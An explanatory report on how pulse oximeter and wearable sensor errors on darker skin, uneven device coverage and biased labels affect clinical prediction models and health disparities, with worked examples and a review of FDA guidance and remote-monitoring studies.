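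Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a handheld instrument instead. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given COVID-19 patients to use at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units took 11,018 readings from 903 patients, each just before drawing arterial blood.

At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device. All five devices overestimated low saturation and underestimated high saturation. The upward shift therefore made readings for dark-skinned patients less accurate when saturation was low, but sometimes more accurate when it was high.

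The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help if their oxygen reading was 94% or lower. With the worst of the five devices, 62.2% of readings for dark-skinned patients were above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower, compared with 26.9% for light-skinned patients. The other devices missed fewer cases, but all five missed more in patients with darker skin. False alarms were less common in those patients.

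A shift of 1.5 points can have such a large effect because many readings are close to the 94% cut-off. Suppose readings for patients with a true saturation of 92% average 93%, with a standard deviation of two points. About 31% of the readings will be above 94%. If the average is 94.5% instead, about 60% will be.

The intensive care patients may have had poor circulation in their fingers, which worsens the error, so the gap could be smaller among people at home. The results also don't apply directly to the more expensive oximeters in hospitals. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a review of one hospital's records, found no clinically significant effect of skin pigment with an advanced device. However, 90% of its measurements came from patients with lighter skin, so it could easily have missed an effect.

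*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) pooled 23 oximeter studies with 59,684 participants. Readings were too high by an average of 0.70 percentage points for light skin, 0.27 for medium and 1.27 for dark. Singh and colleagues treat an average error as relevant only if it exceeds four points, so they suggest these errors may not matter clinically. Martin and colleagues' results are a strong reason to reject that standard, since differences of 1.5 points or less at least doubled the share of cases the oximeters missed.

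### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing each device on at least 150 people in three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers would assess skin tone both by eye, using a ten-shade color scale, and with an instrument. Martin and colleagues note that the current international standard requires only ten people and has no skin-tone requirement.

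The FDA's guidance on pulse oximeters is still a draft, and even the final version won't bind manufacturers. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents under construction. In October 2026, the agency moved the final guidance up to its second-tier priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It publishes documents in that tier only if resources permit.

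Until then, guidance from 2013 remains in place. It too recommended testing on a range of skin tones, and most manufacturers seem to have ignored it. Sleep Review describes a study that found only 25% of the FDA's published clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color. Some manufacturers may have tested for differences without reporting the tests in those summaries. Medtronic has FDA clearance for an oximeter that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

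The draft may also be too lenient. According to Martin and colleagues, it would accept a 1.5-point difference between people at opposite ends of most of the skin-tone range. The differences they found were about that large and produced very unequal rates of missed low oxygen.

### Heart rate at the wrist

According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, the draft guidance doesn't cover general wellness products, so it leaves out many consumer wearables. These usually measure the pulse with green light, which melanin absorbs more strongly than red. But they calculate pulse rate from the timing of dips in the light reaching the sensor, not their depth, so a weaker signal on darker skin should make heart rates noisier but not consistently too high or too low.

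The limited evidence that Singh and colleagues pooled fits this explanation. In four studies that compared wearables with electrical recordings of the heart, the average error was about one beat per minute or less for every skin tone, with no significant bias. But errors varied much more widely for dark skin, where 95% fell between about −34 and +33 beats per minute, compared with −16 and +14 for light skin.

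Whether darker skin caused the wider range is unclear. Only one of the four studies included anyone with the two darkest of six skin types. In that study, Bent and colleagues (2020) tested six wearables on 53 people, 19 of whom had those skin types, and found no clear effect of skin tone on accuracy. Singh and colleagues cite other research that points to a skin-tone bias in wearables. With so few dark-skinned participants, the pooled result can't rule out an effect large enough to matter, and the wider range could come from a few people or from one poor device.

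### From a wrong reading to a wrong prediction

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate in the next day, and a doctor reviews anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The developers trained the model on patients with light skin. The predicted odds of deterioration rise by a quarter for each percentage point the oxygen reading falls. Two patients have the same age, pulse and breathing rate, and both have a true oxygen saturation of 91%.

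| | Patient with light skin | Patient with dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| True saturation | 91% | 91% |
| Oximeter reading | 92% | 93.5% |
| True risk | 12% | 12% |
| Predicted risk | 12% | 8.9% |
| Doctor reviews the patient | Yes | No |

Every part of the model works as its developers intended, but the patient with dark skin gets no review.

Retraining on equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned patients would split the error between the two groups. If both groups were equally common at every reading, the model would learn their average risk, which is 14.0% at a reading of 92% and 10.4% at 93.5%. Both patients would now get a review, but the model would overestimate one patient's risk and underestimate the other's. With skin tone as an input, it could learn a separate relation between reading and risk for each group, if the hospital recorded deterioration equally well in both. But *Smartphone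 tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals don't routinely measure or consistently record skin tone.

The error becomes harder to find if it also affects the label. Suppose the model predicts who will need extra oxygen, and the label is whether staff gave it. Staff rely partly on the same oximeter, so they will give oxygen to fewer dark-skinned patients who need it. The model's low predictions will match those decisions, so its calibration will look good in both groups. An arterial blood test would reveal the error, but in the hospital data described earlier, staff ordered that test half as often for Black patients as for white patients.

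Taking more readings doesn't solve the problem. If each reading has a systematic error $b$ and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $b$ is 1.5 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 3, the typical error is about 3.4 points for one reading and 1.5 for the average of a hundred. It is still 1.5 for the average of a million, because averaging shrinks only the random part of the error.

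Random error can also bias a model if the inputs include more than averages. Wang and colleagues' Fitbit models, for example, used the standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each measure. Suppose a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both have heart rates with a standard deviation of 12 beats per minute. If their devices' errors are as widely spread as those Singh and colleagues found for each skin tone, the recorded standard deviations will be about 14 for the first person and 21 for the second. A model could treat that difference as a difference in health, and more frequent readings would not remove it.

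The error in oxygen readings from patients with dark skin depends on the device and on the true saturation, so a hospital can't correct it by subtracting 1.5 points for all of them. Adjusting by race would be even cruder. Model developers can at least record which oximeter produced each reading and compare a sample of readings with arterial blood tests across the full range of skin tones.

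## Does adding device data narrow disparities?

Wang and colleagues got better predictions for all ten diseases they studied when they added Fitbit data to health records. That doesn't show that the predictions became more equal across groups, because average performance can improve while most of the benefit goes to people whose predictions were already good. A smaller gap in predictive performance between groups would not guarantee a smaller health disparity either, so the two need separate tests.

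### Testing for a narrower performance gap

A direct test uses one set of patients. Researchers train a model on their health records, train it again with device data added, and compare the gap between groups in the two versions. If $e$ is the error rate in group A or B, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta=(e_B^{\text{with}}-e_A^{\text{with}})-(e_B^{\text{without}}-e_A^{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the share of cases the model misses falls from 20% to 16% in A and from 25% to 19% in B. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, so $\Delta$ is −2.

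The test has to include patients who have no device, with the model using whatever data they have. Otherwise it measures only the effect on people who wear devices, who may be a small part of the disadvantaged group. The labels should come from a source that captures outcomes equally well in both groups. The test also needs many cases from each group. If adding device data changes the model's classification of a fifth of the people who have the disease, the margin of error for the change in sensitivity is about 9 percentage points in a group with 100 cases and about 3 in a group with 1,000.

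A limited search found no study that meets these requirements, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues come closest because they compared models with and without Fitbit data on the same people. But their main results are averages over all participants, and their test sets were small even without dividing them by race or income.

Their sample would also limit what a breakdown by group could show. They included only people who had valid Fitbit data on at least half the days over a period of at least 180 days and who had received health care both before and after that period. Low-income participants who met those conditions would be committed Fitbit wearers with fairly steady access to care, so a small gap among them would be weak evidence about other low-income people.

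A newer foundation model has the same limitation. In *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model on both kinds of data from UK Biobank. It outperformed models that used only one kind, especially when predicting far ahead and when some data was missing. The gain with missing data matters for equity because patients without a wearable always lack wearable data. However, a gain averaged over all such patients could still be uneven between groups. Zhang and colleagues warn that unequal device ownership could amplify inequities, and they call for analyses by subgroup.

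### How uneven coverage widens a gap

Suppose a model makes errors for 20% of people in group A and 25% in group B, and device data halves the error rate for anyone who wears a device. If $c$ is the share of a group that wears one and $r$ is the proportion of errors the device removes, the group's new error rate is

$$e'=e(1-cr)$$

The table shows the results when 40% of group A wears a device and coverage in group B varies.

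| Wearers in A | Wearers in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| 40% | 15% | 16% | 23.1% | 7.1 points |
| 40% | 32% | 16% | 21% | 5 points |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 20% | 4 points |
| 40% | 72% | 16% | 16% | None |

With 15% coverage in B, predictions improve for both groups, but the gap grows from 5 points to 7.1. At 32% coverage, the gap stays at 5 points. Equal coverage reduces it to 4 points, but B's error rate remains 1.25 times A's. Closing the gap would require much higher coverage in B than in A.

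Actual wearable use in the United States would widen the gap in this example. In the 2024 national survey, about 52% of richer adults (A) and 32% of the rest (B) used wearables. At those rates, the error rates would be 14.8% and 21%, a gap of 6.2 points. Far fewer people in both groups have wearable data in their health records, so the immediate effect would be smaller.

Even with equal coverage, the gap can grow if the sensor works less well for one group. Suppose 40% of both groups wear a device, but it removes only 30% of errors for wearers in B instead of 50%. B's error rate is then 22%, and the gap grows to 6 points.

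The calculation also assumes that wearers start with the same error rate as the rest of their group. But the people in B who own a device may be those with the fullest records, for whom predictions were already fairly accurate. If wearers make up 15% of B and start with an error rate of 15%, halving that rate lowers the group's overall rate only to 23.9%, and the gap reaches 7.9 points.

The gap can widen without leaving anyone worse off, as in the table, where predictions for B improved in every row. But a wider gap can do direct harm when patients compete for limited places. If a nurse can visit only the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk, finding more of A's cases may push some of B's cases off the list.

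*Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), which describes a foundation model trained on data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, states that better predictions may widen the gap between people with and without wearables. It recommends finding ways to extend the benefits to other devices and forms of data.

### Giving devices to people who don't own one

All of Us gave some participants free Fitbits through a study called WEAR, and Patten and colleagues compared these participants with those who already owned a Fitbit.

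| | Owned a Fitbit | Received one free |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% |
| Household income under $35,000 | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| Inadequate access to health care | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median steps per day | 6,867 | 5,797 |

Free Fitbits roughly doubled the share of participants with low incomes and the share who had difficulty walking. Among participants who owned a Fitbit, white participants took more steps a day than Black participants (a median of 6,898 compared with 6,346), but among those given one, Black participants took slightly more (5,538 compared with 5,413). These figures aren't adjusted for age, and the participants given Fitbits were considerably older, so the figures don't establish who walks more. But a model trained only on owners could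 learn a relation between race and activity that doesn't hold for other people.

WEAR invited only people who had already volunteered for All of Us. In *American Life in Realtime*, Chaturvedi, Angrisani and colleagues (2023) instead invited members of the Understanding America Study, a survey panel drawn at random from all US addresses. Every participant received a Fitbit, and those without internet access also received a tablet with a mobile connection. A help desk dealt with technical problems, and participants who stayed involved earned points they could exchange for money.

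The team expected mistrust and privacy concerns to still keep some people away, so it invited extra people from several groups, including Black, Hispanic and Native American adults and those without a bachelor's degree. It also supplied weights to adjust the sample to match the country's population. The 1,038 participants wore the Fitbit for at least a year and answered health surveys every one to three months.

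Chaturvedi and colleagues write that providing the hardware eliminated differences in participation between social groups. Their letter gives no participation rates to support this, and the project's 2025 results still show losses by age and education. Even when the device is free, people need the time and the wish to take part.

Random sampling should make a model's average performance on this cohort a better guide to its performance across the country. But the cohort is too small for many diseases. If 1% of participants had a stroke in a year, there would be about ten strokes across all groups. The cohort is more useful for common problems such as infections, poor sleep or depression.

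Researchers can measure how representative recruitment affects a model by training one version on device owners who volunteered and another on the random sample. They should then test both versions on members of the random sample who were not used for training. Testing on volunteers could hide the difference, because the first version was trained on similar people.

Giving devices to research participants improves only the data used to train a model. Patients at the clinics that use the model need devices too. If 40% of a clinic's richer patients and 15% of its poorer patients wore a Fitbit, the clinic would still lack device data for more of its poorer patients, even if the model had been trained on perfectly representative Fitbit data.

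### What a rich signal can't fix

If every patient had the same sensor data, coverage would no longer be a problem. Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) studied a situation close to this in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*. They trained a neural network to predict heart failure within five years from ten-second ECGs recorded at Stanford's hospital, and tested it on 160,312 of these recordings. The total in the published version is 326,518 patient encounters. Every patient had a recording from the same 12 leads, but only because a doctor had ordered one.

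| Patients | AUROC, all ages | AUROC, aged 0 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Hispanic | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.82 |

With all ages combined, the model's accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Among the youngest patients, however, it ranked Black patients much less accurately than anyone else, and the gap was largest among women. A developer who checked race and age separately would have missed this. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 95% interval for young Black patients is wide, from 0.64 to 0.75, which suggests the group had fewer than 100 cases of heart failure.

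Kaur and colleagues found that neither training on equal numbers from each racial group nor training a separate model for each group removed the gap. Both remedies reduced the amount of training data, so the test may have understated their benefit. Adding race, sex and age as inputs narrowed the gap among young patients, but partly by making predictions worse for the other groups.

Changing the cut-off helped more. The best single cut-off for all patients was a predicted risk of 20%. Lowering it to 15% for young Black women added 21 percentage points to the share of their heart failure cases that the model detected. The share of alarms that were correct also rose by 3 points, which is unusual when a cut-off falls and may reflect the small number of cases. A new cut-off does not improve how the model ranks patients by risk, so the model would still be worse at identifying which of these women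 are at risk.

One possible cause is that some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that would suggest disease in a white patient. Only 4% of the patients were Black, so the network had few examples from which to learn the difference.

The other possible cause is the label, a heart failure diagnosis in Stanford's records. Kaur and colleagues note that doctors may miss heart failure more often in Black patients and in women. If the model correctly predicted a high risk for a woman with undiagnosed heart failure, that prediction would count as an error.

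A rough calculation suggests that missing diagnoses in the test data can't explain much of the gap. Let $f$ be the share of patients labeled healthy who actually developed heart failure. If doctors miss cases at random, the measured score is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-f)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+0.5f$$

because the model has an even chance of ranking a recorded case above an unrecorded one. For a true AUROC of 0.81 to appear as 0.69, $f$ would have to be 39%. Yet only 8.7% of all patients aged 0 to 40 had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure within five years. The signal, the small amount of training data on young Black patients, and chance are all more likely explanations. The formula does not apply if the cases doctors miss are unusual, for example because they have the clearest ECG signs.

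The 8.7% is very high for people of that age. They were hospital patients whose doctors had ordered an ECG, and the team counted someone as free of heart failure only if the record showed at least five years of follow-up. That rule excludes many healthy people who never came back. It affects the size of the predicted risks more than how patients rank by risk, but the share of people excluded could also differ by race.

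### What a different label can do

An earlier study of knee X-rays shows that a sensor or scan can contain information that the usual label leaves out. In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues investigated why Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

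One study trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain instead of the severity grade a radiologist would give. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain, the difference would be 9.1 points among people with the same radiologist's grade and 5.7 points among people with the same network prediction.

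Both measures came from the same X-rays, so the improvement did not require richer data. A network trained to copy radiologists' grades would probably not have learned to detect damage that the grading system ignores. The study used patients' own reports of pain because they were the outcome of interest, and these reports don't depend on whether a doctor took the pain seriously. The new score helps account for the disparity, but reducing it would require doctors to use the score and patients to get treatment that helps.

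The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different changes. Pierson and colleagues changed the label but used the same signal, while Kaur and colleagues kept the label and changed the mix of training patients, the inputs and the cut-off. Newer ECG models are first pretrained on a million or more recordings, which may help them learn patterns in small patient groups. But if the final label is still a hospital diagnosis, pretraining won't correct any errors in that label.

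Even a perfect signal can leave a disparity in place when the label is poor. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 have atrial fibrillation, and a watch flags exactly those 200 people. Clinicians have diagnosed 90 of the cases in A and 45 in B, and the model is trained to predict those diagnoses. If the model also has an input that reveals the group, such as a postcode, it will learn that a positive result from the watch means a 90% risk in A and a 45% risk in B. A clinic that calls in everyone with a predicted risk above 50% will see all 100 people with atrial fibrillation in A but miss all 100 in B.

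Researchers can separate the effect of device data from the effect of the label by training four versions of a model, with and without device data for each of two labels. One label would be the recorded diagnosis, and the other would come from testing everyone in the same way. If adding device data narrows the gap whichever label is used, the device data is responsible. If the gap narrows only when the label changes, collecting more sensor data would not have helped. Researchers should evaluate all four versions against the uniform test results, since the recorded diagnoses may be the source of the error.

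### Do patients' outcomes converge?

Home monitoring can help every participant equally and still leave a disparity unchanged or widen it. Suppose average systolic blood pressure is 140 in group A and 150 in group B, and monitoring lowers it by 5 points in anyone who takes part. If everyone takes part, the averages fall to 135 and 145, and the gap is still 10 points. If 60% of A and 30% of B take part, the averages fall to 137 and 148.5, and the gap grows to 11.5 points. The gap narrows only if participants in B benefit more than those in A, or if a larger share of B than of A takes part.

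A trial can therefore show no difference in benefit by race even though the racial gap widens in a health system that adopts the program. To detect this, researchers have to report results for everyone eligible in each group, including those who declined. They also need to test whether the effect differs between groups, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another may only mean that the second group was smaller.

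The Philadelphia trial of home blood pressure checks after childbirth is the clearest example so far of a program that narrowed a racial gap. It equalized the share of women with a blood pressure reading across racial groups. A far larger trial would be needed to determine whether the checks also reduce strokes and other serious complications among Black women.

Reviews of remote monitoring usually report average effects. In the newsletter *The Quantified Few*, techysurgeon describes a review by Kelly and colleagues (2024) of telehealth for hypertension and diabetes, covering 106,261 patients. Telemonitoring lowered systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and HbA1c by about 0.4 percentage points.

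In an earlier, less encouraging review, Noah and colleagues examined 27 randomized trials of wearable sensors for remote monitoring, published between January 2000 and October 2016. According to Healthcare Dive, they found no statistically significant effect on body mass index, weight, waist circumference, body fat, or systolic or diastolic blood pressure. Results were better when monitoring came with personal coaching or followed an established model of behavior change.

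The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. Kelly and colleagues looked at people with hypertension or diabetes, whose doctors can change a drug when a reading is high. Noah and colleagues included activity trackers and a wider range of conditions, and a step count gives a doctor less to act on. The trials Noah and colleagues reviewed are also at least ten years old. A nonsignificant result may mean that a review had too little data to detect a modest effect.

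Neither average shows whether disadvantaged patients gained more or less than others. If a device works mainly when a nurse or coach responds to its data, handing out devices in clinics without staff to respond could equalize coverage but leave health outcomes as unequal as before.

Some programs have worked well for patients with poor access to care. techysurgeon cites three, although the newsletter's author has a commercial interest in this kind of care through a company called RevelAi Health:

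- At a safety-net hospital in the Bronx, HbA1c fell by 3.0 percentage points in patients with type 2 diabetes who had remote monitoring with a glucose monitor, compared with 2.1 points under usual care.
- At a rural health center in California, where two-thirds of patients in the program spoke Spanish, systolic blood pressure fell by 20 mmHg with connected devices and coaching.
- The EXTEND trial enrolled mostly Black patients whose disease had stayed uncontrolled, and used equipment and staff that their clinics already had. The cited publication describes only the trial's design and the patients at the start.

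The Bronx result is the most informative of the three because it has a comparison group. HbA1c fell by 2.1 points even under usual care, so without that group the monitors' apparent effect of 0.9 points would have looked more than three times as large. The newsletter gives no comparison group for the 20 mmHg fall in California. Part of that fall may have happened anyway, since people who enter a program when their blood pressure is unusually high tend to have lower readings later.

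These programs show that device-based care can reach disadvantaged patients and may help them, but none compares disadvantaged patients with better-off ones. Suppose glucose monitoring lowers HbA1c by 0.9 points for every patient who gets it. If a safety-net hospital provides it to 15% of its diabetes patients and a richer hospital to 40%, average HbA1c falls by about 0.14 points at the first and 0.36 at the second. The safety-net program would help its patients even as the gap between the two hospitals grew by more than 0.2 points.

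The way insurers pay for monitoring can widen or narrow the gaps in who gets monitored. Medicare's ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year program that began in July 2026, pays organizations to manage chronic disease with connected devices and other technology. An organization gets the full payment if a large enough share of its patients reach a target, such as lower blood pressure. The program pays more for rural patients, but techysurgeon warns that the scoring rule rewards organizations for enrolling people who were likely to do well anyway.

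Suppose an organization receives full payment only if at least 60% of its patients reach the target. Monitoring raises the share who reach it from 55% to 70% among patients with good internet access, and from 10% to 40% among patients with poor access. The gain is twice as large in the second group, yet an organization that enrolled equal numbers from each would have only 55% of its patients at the target and would lose part of its payment. To reach 60%, it would have to fill two-thirds of its places with patients who have good access. Adjusting the payment for patients' circumstances, or paying for improvement instead of the final level, would reduce the incentive to favor patients with good access.
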